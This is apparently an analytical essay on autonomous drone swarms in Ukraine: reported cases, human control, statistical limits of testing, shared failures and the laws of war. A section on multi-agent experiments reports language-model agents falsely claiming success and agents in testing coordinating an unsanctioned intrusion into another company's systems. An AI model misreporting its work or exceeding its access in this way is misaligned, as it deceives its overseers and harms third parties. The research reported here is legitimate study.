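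In all the accounts, people choose the targets. Fink said the drones can either fly to an area by themselves before human pilots take over for the attack, or carry out strikes on targets that operators have selected. He said his company could not yet trust technology to decide "what's a valid target". On this description, a human is in the loop and the system is semi-autonomous in US terms. After approval, however, the software decides when a target is destroyed and the bombing can stop.

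Pasika, a rival system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering in Lviv, works in a similar way. It guides drones to an area chosen in advance, where they circle and communicate by radio until an operator assigns them targets. A drone operator in Ukraine's National Guard told the article's reporters that Pasika had helped stop massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for drones flown one at a time. His account is a user's impression and includes no figures.

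### How widely Ukraine uses swarms

In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026) write that Ukraine already uses swarm systems and urge NATO to follow quickly. According to RUSI's commentary, however, nobody has used swarms "on any meaningful scale" on Ukraine's battlefields. Ukrainian officials' accounts are closer to RUSI's. Danylo Tsvok, who heads a defence ministry AI centre, told AFP in 2026 that swarms were in a testing phase. Andrii Lebedenko, a deputy commander-in-chief, said the projects were growing but not large-scale, and that mass deployment was possible in the coming years.

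Much of this disagreement is about what "swarm" means. RUSI reserves "swarming" for groups that react collectively to new situations, and describes current practice as one operator running several platforms. The Decoder reports that military experts expect hundreds of drones in a full-scale swarm. Swarmer's groups of three count as swarms if the drones only need to exchange information and divide tasks. A hundred missions with three drones each would come to about 300 flights, a small number in a war where small drones cause most of the casualties.

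Several of the people who disagree about swarms have a commercial interest in them. Swarmer listed its shares on Nasdaq in 2026. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who told AFP that swarms were "totally overhyped", heads The Fourth Law, a company that specialises in drone autonomy more broadly. The British arms manufacturer BAE Systems wrote in May 2026 that swarms were "a long way from being deployed in reality", but its *Stop operating drones. Start commanding swarms* (2026) advertises a controller that the company offers as the solution. RUSI and the Ukrainian officials have less reason to talk swarms down, so their doubts deserve more weight. However, Tsvok added that there was much he could not discuss, so the public record may understate what Ukraine has tried.

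In November 2026 the Ukrainian government said it was working to expand a simpler form of group control. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes cargo drones that take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation to an area that an operator marks on a map. The software calculates routes for the whole group so that the drones don't collide. As described, the drones follow this group plan and don't adjust it among themselves. The operator can switch between drones with one click and flies each by hand in the final minutes. The ministry credits the technology with helping one battalion, the Da Vinci Wolves, double its deliveries within a month. RUSI thinks armies miss gains like this when they wait for a fully autonomous swarm.

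### Trials of mixed groups and spoken commands

Most of the cases so far involve one type of drone or a few similar types. A 2026 flight test used software called IntelliSwarm to combine two different types. Some were Banshees, which resemble loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target to dive into), and others were Red Cat reconnaissance aircraft. *Another Way Autonomous Swarms Are Learning to Think Together*, an article on the Israeli security news site iHLS, reports that the group had no lead drone and that each aircraft made its own decisions on board and exchanged mission data with the rest.

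The article also says that the software reassigns roles when the group loses a drone, but does not say that this happened during the test. It relies on another trade publication and omits the number of drones, the number of attempts, any account of jamming, and what a person would approve before an attack. The trial provides no failure rate, but it is evidence that different kinds of machines can share one coordination system, which matters because a scout and a bomber do different jobs.

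BAE Systems similarly says its own controller has coordinated several air and ground vehicles and taken orders in ordinary language, but it also gives no numbers.

A demonstration by the American company Auterion is easier to assess because a reporter watched it. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Bloomberg news agency's report, describes five quadcopters taking off from a cornfield in Maryland and forming a V. Their target was a working British tank from the Cold War. The operator marked five patches of the tank on the image from the lead drone's camera, lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. The drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the side of the tank one after another with chalk bombs, and one drone caught fire.

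Here the operator chose the target and the five points of impact, so a person divided the work among the drones. The drones kept formation and each tracked its own patch of the image, so they could have followed the tank if it had moved. The day was clear, and nobody tried to shoot the drones down.

The Pentagon wants commanders to direct much larger and more varied groups of machines by talking to them. In January 2026 it opened a $100 million contest for software it calls an orchestrator. Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes a system that can turn a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for machines from any manufacturer. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads one of the sponsoring groups, wants people to state the effects, constraints, timing and priorities instead of clicking through menus (Defense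 One, 2026). Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI joined the contest, which was to last six months, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

Two other AI companies set different limits on their involvement. OpenAI partnered with two defence firms that the Pentagon had selected. According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), its technology would only translate spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not be used for running the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting. Language models do the same kind of translation in civilian research, and in both settings the model may misread an order. According to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but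 after an internal ethics review the company told the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing altogether.

None of these reports, the latest from April 2026, names a winner or describes a contest flight in which spoken orders directed real drones. The contest is therefore better evidence of what the Pentagon lacks than of what swarms can do.

### The test near Bakhmut

In all the combat cases above, a person chose the targets. In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker at the Ukrainian company Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test roughly two years earlier in which software chose them. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays the interview. Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, where the software searched for targets and attacked them in what Kokhanovskyy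 called "Terminator mode".

The Ukrainian news site Glavcom, in *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, adds that the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes before that mode began. People had chosen the area, but once the mode began they received no video and could not intervene. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said.

Piloted drones later inspected the area, and Kokhanovskyy said the results included "a couple of soldiers, one truck". No footage of the attack exists. According to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, a military unit ran the test and Kokhanovskyy did not oversee it. The claim that the drones killed people therefore comes from a supplier repeating what soldiers concluded from the scene. On a heavily contested front, artillery or an ordinary drone could have left similar remains. Small Wars Journal's *Fully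 Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't.

The date is also uncertain. Glavcom places the test two years before the interview and during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, but Ukraine's main counter-offensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a local attack in 2024, or he may have misdated the test by a year.

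If two soldiers and a truck were the only targets hit, and one drone hit each, seven of the ten drones are unaccounted for. They may have found nothing, missed, crashed or hit something that another drone had already destroyed. No account describes the drones exchanging information or dividing up the search area, although Small Wars Journal calls them a small swarm. Each could have searched alone with the same target profile, and without coordination, several could have dived at the same truck.

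The test would still be significant as an unsupervised attack, because earlier claims were weaker. Glavcom cites a 2021 UN report suggesting that a Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopter might have attacked autonomously in Libya, but nobody confirmed any deaths. HuffPost Greece mentions 2023 reports that Ukrainian drones had found and struck vehicles unaided, again without known casualties. In the Bakhmut case, someone involved in supplying the drones says openly that they killed people. His account makes the claim more credible than a rumour, although his company benefits if customers believe it.

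### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported from Zaporizhzhia for The New York Times on a Russian attack of 6 July 2026 that left physical evidence. A Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone, flew towards a petrol station, crashed into a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Outlook India (2026) reported an early official count of two deaths and nine injuries.

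Investigators found that the drone had no antenna. It carried a Jetson Orin, a commercial minicomputer from Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer's contents were not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could examine the terrain images that helped the drone stay on course and the code that showed which objects its makers had trained it to attack, including propane tanks. The specialists concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to a specific petrol station, where software would choose the exact target.

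Short reports of the strike often omit who chose the station. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes deaths "without a human in the loop", and Kramer's headline describes the drone as guided entirely by AI. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that operators directed the drone to a specific station and that it selected a target only in the last part of the flight. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert whom Kramer quotes, calls the drone "a preprogrammed tool" trained to track specific objects.

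These descriptions lead to different classifications. A defender of the weapon could argue that the tanks at one chosen station were a specific target group, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under US policy. The ICRC's definition probably makes it autonomous, because no person picked the object it would strike. In either case, a person chose a civilian petrol station. Local air defence officials say that Russia has repeatedly aimed its test drones at such stations and at military recruitment centres.

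The deaths also did not result from the software's choice of target. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach and exploded near people sheltering below. Nobody has suggested that it mistook them for propane tanks, and a drone following fixed coordinates could have hit the same building. The strike shows that Russia sent a self-targeting weapon into a city but reveals little about how well such a weapon distinguishes one object from another.

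The evidence comes almost entirely from the Ukrainian side. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news site, notes that the New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, not the one that killed the three civilians. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it made the computers in those two, but that model, the Jetson Orin, can do many jobs, including navigation. The stronger evidence is the target-recognition code, which Ukrainian officials described but outsiders have not published. Russia has not confirmed the account. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, said the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

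The drone that killed the three civilians was one of about six that flew as a group without transmitting radio signals, so they could not have exchanged bids as in an auction. They could still have coordinated by using cameras to watch one another, but none of the accounts reports this. Six drones launched together with the same terrain images and destination would look like a group even if each flew independently.

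Ukraine has run comparable tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in Russian-occupied Crimea over several months. The targets were fuel depots and military equipment, and he said there were no civilian victims, according to La Nación's *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA*. In the published accounts, he did not say how many drones took part or whether they coordinated. The tests seem to conflict with Ukraine's stated rule that a person must approve the final attack.

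### Whether human control is still more effective

Anthony King, a scholar of war at the University of Exeter, responded to the Bakhmut test by arguing that full autonomy may be technically possible, but human control is more effective at the present stage of the war and ethically preferable, according to Glavcom. Tom's Hardware cites an unnamed academic who went further, concluding that the test must have demonstrated the military value of keeping humans in the loop.

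The test supports that conclusion only if Ukraine dropped the method because it performed badly. Kokhanovskyy says that the defence ministry's ban prevented wider use, and that the government is discussing with manufacturers whether to relax it. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* notes that it is unclear how the drones performed compared with human pilots. It adds that drones that attack anything in an area could hit their own side or civilians, so commanders must plan each launch with great care. An army has fewer occasions to use such drones if it must keep them away from its own soldiers.

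Armies' choices give King's view some support. Swarmer's software sets the timing but a person chooses the target, and Ukraine's cargo drones return to manual control at the end. Until the recent tests, both armies used machine vision on a large scale only for the last part of an attack, after a pilot had picked the target. These choices suggest that human judgement is worth the trouble of keeping a radio link. A trial comparing the two methods would be stronger evidence, because law, caution and habit also influence what armies choose.

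The comparison favours the machine when jamming cuts the link, because the alternative to an unsupervised drone is then no drone at all, or one that flies to fixed coordinates. Kramer reports that a self-targeting drone can be more accurate than a munition sent to fixed coordinates, and that drone pilots have become prime targets. This is consistent with King's claim, which concerns the present stage of the war. Better jamming or software that recognised targets more reliably would weaken that claim. In the petrol station attack of July 2026, Russia's software was still too limited to get the drone past an apartment building.

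### Whether a large group has done both

The combat cases differ in how much the machines coordinated and in who selected the targets.

| Case | Machines | Reported coordination | Who selected the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer missions | Usually 3–8 | Drones settle who strikes and when | A person |
| Test near Bakhmut | 10 | None | Software |
| Strike in Zaporizhzhia | About 6 | None | People chose the station, software the object |
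| Ukrainian tests in Crimea | Not reported | None | Software |
| Russian V2U drones | Not reported | Drones attack in order, by sight | Software, in some trials |

The V2U, a Russian attack drone in combat use since February 2025, comes closest to combining the two. According to The Straits Times, each drone in a group has wings of a different colour. A red drone might take the highest-priority target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it attacks the red drone's target instead. The drones need no radio for this because, like Reynolds's simulated birds, they respond to what they can see of their neighbours. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack too early and draw its followers along with it.

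Tom's Hardware separately reports that Russia spent months testing the V2U's ability to choose its own targets. If the two descriptions apply to the same flights, a small group of drones has already coordinated and attacked without anyone approving the targets. Neither source says that the flights were the same, and neither gives the size of a group. The coordination is also rudimentary, because the order of attack is fixed before launch. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missiles have divided targets within a salvo in a comparable way for more than 20 years.

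Larger attacks have taken place, but without reported coordination of this kind. In 2025 Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb struck Russian strategic bombers with 117 partly autonomous drones. RUSI calls the attack "swarm-like" and credits autopilots and machine vision, but does not describe the drones dividing the targets among themselves. Russia launches long-range Shahed drones by the hundred, and Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticizes the routine use of "swarm" for these attacks. RUSI cites evidence that, without software for joint planning, Russian salvos of hundreds are less efficient than smaller ones. The Israeli army reportedly used a swarm in Gaza in 2021 to find groups firing rockets, but it is unclear how those drones communicated.

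There is no verified case of a large group that coordinated and chose its own targets in combat, but one could have occurred without being verified. Drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, according to Small Wars Journal. An observer on the ground would see several drones arrive together but could not tell whether they had divided the targets among themselves. Investigators learned as much as they did in Zaporizhzhia because someone had failed to encrypt the computer. Armies also have reasons to keep successful tests secret, as Ukraine apparently did for two years.

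Small groups of drones are close to attacking autonomously. A Swarmer team of three already divides the work of an attack and waits for a person to authorise it. If recognition software like that in the Molniya supplied the target and the drones no longer waited for authorisation, the team would be an autonomous swarm. A swarm of hundreds would need more than these changes, because Swarmer's largest reported test involved 25 drones, and the trials with 100 or more took place without an enemy trying to break the links between them.

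## Whether testing can show that coordinated weapons are reliable

An army that wanted to send out fifty drones without supervision would have to use trials without a real enemy to estimate how often the group would fail in war. According to the argument from error, some failures will occur in conditions that no test covered. When the machines run the same software, one failure can spread across the whole group. A person outside the system can catch some of these failures before they do much harm, so armed forces should keep people in a position to intervene.

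This is a claim about results, and it would no longer be convincing if weapons stopped failing. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) gives a detailed version that leaves law and morality aside and assumes the weapon works properly most of the time.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a weapon completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true chance of failing in each trial is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance:

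$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a weapon completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. A weapon that fails once in every hundred uses would still pass all 300 trials about one time in twenty. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. To show with the same confidence that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 uses, an army would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

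Published swarm research rarely involves trials on this scale. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) surveyed 330 papers that proposed new ways to control swarms, verify their behaviour or manage their tasks. Only 8% included any outdoor experiments, and only 1% tested more than three aircraft. The paper reports 140 outdoor flights of its own, which is a lot by comparison, but even if all of them had been flawless, they could only show that the failure rate is probably below about 2%. Armies may have longer test records that they keep secret.

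Testers also cannot try every situation. If each of twenty drones can be in ten states, such as searching, attacking or out of contact, the group has 10²⁰ joint states. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would take about 3,200 years to check them all.

This number somewhat overstates the difficulty. If the drones were interchangeable, only the number in each state would matter, which leaves about ten million combinations, and a simulator could run them all. But drones in a real swarm are not interchangeable, because each has its own position and its own neighbours within radio range. The order of events matters too, as it did when the three search aircraft settled on different values depending on when a link failed.

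### Fifty drones with the same flaw

The formula assumes independent trials, but drones with the same software may not fail independently. In one group of fifty drones, for example, each drone might have an independent 1% chance of making an error on a mission. In another group of fifty, all the drones might share a flaw that a particular condition triggers on 1% of missions, causing every drone to make the error.

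| | Independent errors | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors per mission | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Missions without any error | 60.5% | 99% |
| Missions with five or more errors | About 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Missions on which all fifty err | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 in 100 |

The group with the shared flaw looks better on most missions, but over a hundred missions it has a 63% chance of at least one in which its operators lose control of every drone. If the drones' errors were independent, this would almost never happen. Real groups fall between these extremes, since drones with the same software may view a target from different angles and make different mistakes.

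A shared flaw is also much harder to find. If the army flies fifty drones together six times without a failure, it has run only six trials for a flaw that affects all fifty at once, even though the 300 clean drone flights seem to satisfy the 1% standard. A shared flaw that appears in 1% of group flights has a 94% chance of staying hidden through all six.

Engineers call such an event a common-mode failure. Scharre gives the civilian example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup generators at once. Military cases are harder to identify. Loizos (2025) writes in *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* that more than a dozen drone boats failed in one US Navy exercise. Her account does not give the cause, though a common fault is an obvious suspicion.

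Scharre argues that people protect against this kind of failure because they differ from one another. One soldier may make a terrible mistake, but thousands are very unlikely to make the same one at the same time. This is a good reason to prefer fifty operators to one program, but a weaker reason to put one operator in charge of fifty drones, because that operator's mistake could affect the whole group. A single supervisor still helps if he or she has information that the drones lack, but an operator who sees only the drones' own labels on a screen will repeat the software's errors.

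### Unfamiliar conditions and deception

Software that learned to recognise targets from examples can fail when conditions differ from those examples. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from a US advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal attacks, compares such software with older defensive systems, which follow explicit if-then rules that let engineers trace why an input produced an output. A trained model has no list of rules to trace, and its accuracy can drop without warning. In ARI's example, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would perform badly over Germany or Russia. Testers can add pictures of German villages, but they can hardly predict what a village will look like after a month of shelling. A model may also report high confidence when it is wrong, so a rule that it should attack only when confident gives limited protection.

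An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the conditions in which the weapons operate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers put a few stickers on a stop sign. The stickers looked like graffiti to a person, but image-recognition software classified the sign as a speed limit sign. An army could use the same principle to hide its tanks from the enemy's software or to make that software classify an ambulance as a target.

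The 3/n bound applies only if the weapon meets the same mix of conditions in war as in testing, and an enemy can use deception to change that mix. A pattern that causes errors in 1% of trials could cause them in every battle once the enemy discovers it and paints it on vehicles. Armies will uncover some weaknesses if they hire people to attack their own systems first, but an enemy who captures a drone has longer to study it, as the Ukrainian specialists did when they examined the target-recognition code from the Zaporizhzhia strike.

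### Behaviour that no single drone shows

A group can also fail when every member works as designed. Suppose each drone attacks only if it calculates at least a 90% probability that an object is a missile launcher. Three drones detect the same object, and each calculates 70%, so none would attack alone. They share their results and treat them as independent evidence. Starting from even odds, the combined odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which gives a probability of 93%, so the group attacks.

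The calculation is correct if the three observations are independent. If all three drones run the same software, and it misread the same tarpaulin each time, the probability is still only 70%. Testing one drone would never reveal this error because it occurs only when several drones observe an ambiguous object.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous AI, makes the same point about accidents in general and concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. Grey and Segerie add that well-tested military systems could produce catastrophic results when they interact. An army can test its own drones together, but it cannot test how they will interact with the enemy's.

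Physical machines have already had simpler accidents of this kind. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an autonomous boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another autonomous boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, and testing either one alone could not have produced the collision.

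Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents are inevitable in complex systems where one failure quickly causes others. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a leaking seal caused two cooling pumps to shut down. Workers had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have alerted the operators. Several automatic safety systems responded within 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve.

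This theory gives stronger support to the claim that testing will miss some failures than to the case for human oversight. Any system with a failure rate above zero will eventually fail, including an army in which people make every decision. The operators at Three Mile Island were present throughout the accident but could not understand what was happening. A person is more likely to help if the system leaves enough time to act and offers a simple, safe action, such as calling off the attack.

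### Weapons that keep learning

Most AI systems stop learning before they enter service, but a continual learning system keeps learning from new data after deployment. The defence researcher Ayeza Areej argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that this weakens certification, because a system's behaviour can change after testers approve it. An enemy could use camouflage or electronic interference to influence what it learns. She stresses that neither the Bakhmut test nor the Zaporizhzhia strike involved a weapon of this kind.

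Statistically, each update creates a new weapon with few or no trials of its own. Results from the earlier version are still useful if the change is small, but even a small change to a trained model can affect cases the engineers did not consider.

If coordinated drones share what they learn, one misleading experience can give all of them the same flaw. If each drone learns separately, they are less likely to fail together, but an army with fifty drones soon has fifty different weapons to test. The simplest solution is to prevent learning during missions, collect the data, and retrain and retest the software at base. This gives up the ability to adapt during a battle, which is the main reason to want such a weapon. Areej instead proposes strict limits on where and when adaptive weapons operate, with constant monitoring and a way to deactivate them.

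### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Much of the recent experimental evidence on group failures comes from AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks in several steps. Researchers can run these agents thousands of times and deliberately plant errors, which would be expensive and dangerous with armed drones.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in the instructions of one agent and counted how many others relied on it. In groups where a central agent assigned the work, the error spread to all the workers once the central agent had accepted it. In one widely used framework, it reached a large share of the group by the second message step. In the paper's model, repetition also makes an agent more likely to accept an error. If each message from a neighbour has a 30% chance of convincing an agent, messages from three neighbours have a 66% chance,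 even if all three are repeating the same original mistake.

The structure of a group greatly affects how well it tolerates faults. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 29,000 runs in which researchers introduced faults into the messages between agents. Groups without a hierarchy still completed 53% of their tasks, because information could reach its destination by another route. Groups arranged in a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3%. This favours decentralised control, although a 53% success rate is far too low for a weapon. In the same study, 21% of failures gave no immediate signal, so a supervisor who waits for an alarm would miss failures like these.

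Having another machine check the work may leave most errors uncorrected. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test by Barrak in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A bad initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. A machine critic or human supervisor who relies on the planner's description of the task has little chance of noticing that the description is wrong.

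Testing one hazard at a time is not enough either. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested agents based on 16 models on tasks with hazards such as planted instructions and software faults, first separately and then together. In the combined runs, 18.9% of the failures did not appear in any of the matching runs with a single hazard. Agents falsely claimed success in 27% of runs without added hazards and in 61% of runs with all of them. Combat also combines hazards, so a swarm that copes with jamming, smoke and the loss of a member in separate tests might fail when it meets all three at once.

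Groups of agents have also caused harm without anyone planting an error. In July 2026, agents being tested by OpenAI coordinated an unsanctioned intrusion into another company's systems, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

These results are only indirect evidence about weapons, because the agents exchange sentences, while most drone swarms exchange positions, bids and sensor readings, which software can check more strictly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that evidence of correlated failures in deployed groups of agents is still limited. But the experiments show that errors can pass through a group unnoticed, so anyone who claims that a particular swarm is immune should have to demonstrate it.

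### Human error, limits and long records

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that people make mistakes too. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery misidentified a British Tornado aircraft as an enemy missile. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly failed, and the operator approved the shot, which killed the crew. The case shows that human approval does not guarantee safety. The argument from error depends only on people catching enough of the software's mistakes to outweigh the mistakes and delays they add. How often supervisors catch such mistakes under pressure is a separate empirical question.

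CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, a study by a US defence research organisation, argues more broadly that common fears about autonomy overlook how armed forces use weapons as one part of a larger process, and that the feared failures pose little actual risk. This is a fair criticism of scenarios in which a drone strays and kills large numbers of people. However, much of that process consists of people planning missions, choosing areas and checking for friendly troops. CNA's point therefore counts against relying on human approval of each strike, but it supports human oversight at other stages.

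Limiting where and how long a weapon can operate is probably the best response because it reduces harm even if nobody knows the failure rate. Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, while the Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. If the same fault made both mistake civilian equipment for an enemy radar, the Harpy would have far more opportunities to find a wrong target. Each can destroy only one target, but a drone that carried several missiles could repeat the error until it ran out.

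A limit works only if it still holds when the weapon fails. If a drone uses satellite navigation to stay inside its permitted area, an enemy can lead it out by sending false satellite signals. A range limit set by a small fuel tank is much harder to defeat. Limits also don't protect civilians who are already inside the area. Because a commander has to choose the limits before launch, they are a form of human oversight. They therefore support the need for people, even if they make approval of each strike less important.

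Simulation widens the range of conditions that testers can try. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) simulates battles between swarms and calls full physical replication at its scale impractical. To check its simplified equations, it runs many random simulations in which drones drop out of the fight. The paper states that these runs test how well the equations handle losses and do not validate any particular aircraft, sensor, radio or weapon. A million simulated missions without a failure would similarly put the failure rate below three in a million, but only inside the simulator. If the simulator leaves out smoke, for example, those missions do not test how the weapons perform in it.

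Mathematical proof can go further than simulation for some properties. A proof that drones will keep a safe distance can cover every possible arrangement of the group if its assumptions about speed, position and radio delay are correct. Outdoor tests like the 140 flights check such assumptions. Nobody can write a comparable proof that a recognition program will always identify an ambulance, because nobody can specify exactly how every ambulance looks to a camera. Other guarantees are impossible in principle. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that no method that avoids random choices can guarantee agreement if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one member may crash.

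Some defensive weapons have been in real use for decades. ARI lists the Phalanx gun, the Aegis naval system and the Patriot, all of which can select and attack targets under defined conditions. Such a record is better evidence than any simulation, but the error rate depends on what one counts. In the 2003 invasion, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two of their 11 engagements. Army investigators called that rate of 18% unacceptable, although with so few engagements the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. This rate is more relevant to whether a shot will hit the right target. Coalition aircraft also flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights, which is a more relevant measure of how dangerous it is to fly near a Patriot.

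Scharre reports that the army has since corrected the faults. A long record is a good reason to keep using such a system against missiles and aircraft, under the same rules and with a trained crew, but it provides little support for using a group of drones to search a town with learned recognition.

### Whether better machines weaken the argument

As recognition software improves, having an operator approve each strike becomes less useful. Suppose an operator catches half of all wrong attacks and mistakenly stops 1% of correct ones. If the software is wrong in 1% of 10,000 proposed attacks, the operator prevents 50 wrong attacks and stops 99 correct ones. Many people would accept that, since an army can often repeat a missed attack but cannot undo a wrongful death. If the software's error rate falls to 0.01%, the operator prevents about one wrong attack in every 20,000 proposals and stops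 about 200 correct ones. Once the error rate is low enough, the operator does more harm than good, at least if the only aim is to reduce errors.

The danger of shared failure may not decline as quickly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. An army that bought recognition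 software from three suppliers might therefore get less protection than it expected, although these studies tested language models and not target recognition.

Two programs' errors can become more correlated even as their shared failures become rarer. Suppose each program is wrong 20% of the time, and when one is wrong, the other is also wrong in half the cases. Both are then wrong 10% of the time. If improved versions are each wrong only 2% of the time, but always together, both are wrong 2% of the time. The improved pair is safer, but the second program no longer catches any of the first one's mistakes. A human check, or a sensor that works on a different principle, would then be more valuable than another program of the same type.

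Improvement also changes how armies use their weapons. If an army responds to a tenfold fall in the error rate by launching ten times as many drones, it can expect the same number of errors. It may also send better drones into places, such as towns, where it would not have risked the old ones. The argument from error therefore weakens most as a reason to require human approval of each strike by reliable weapons in familiar conditions. It remains a stronger reason to limit where, for how long and in what numbers drones operate, and to keep the ability to stop a whole group, because these measures protect against the rare failure that affects every drone.

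Testing has to expand as the weapons become more reliable. Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials without a failure, and the army has to repeat many of those trials after a major software update.

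## Whether the laws of war require human judgement

A legal argument for human oversight could hold even if autonomous systems made no errors, because it concerns who must make certain decisions in war. Most of the written rules on those decisions are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. The ICRC regards the main rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

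The Protocol does not mention autonomous weapons, and states disagree about what it implies for them. In November 2026, states agreed to spend two more years developing an international instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

Many of the rules apply to "attacks", which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about whether several strikes by a group of drones within an hour are one attack or many, and whether an attack begins at launch or when a sensor finds a target. In its own view, each engagement of a person or object is a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, a commander who launches ten drones must judge all their possible strikes before any of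 them has found a target. If attacks began only when a drone selected something, nobody would be able to judge them beforehand.

### Distinction

The principle of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. An enemy tank usually meets this test by its nature. A hotel may meet it while troops are staying there and stop meeting it when they leave.

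A commander can judge before launch that any enemy tank in an area will probably still be a lawful target an hour later, but a judgement about a hotel or a bus can become outdated much sooner. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. Software could recognise the bus correctly and still attack it unlawfully, because the shape of a bus does not show who is using it.

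Judgements about people are harder to make in advance. Civilians lose their protection while they directly take part in hostilities, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or when wounds leave them defenceless. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack the thief during the theft if the thief wants to help the enemy, but not if the thief wants to sell the weapons for personal profit, even though a camera would record the same scene in both cases.

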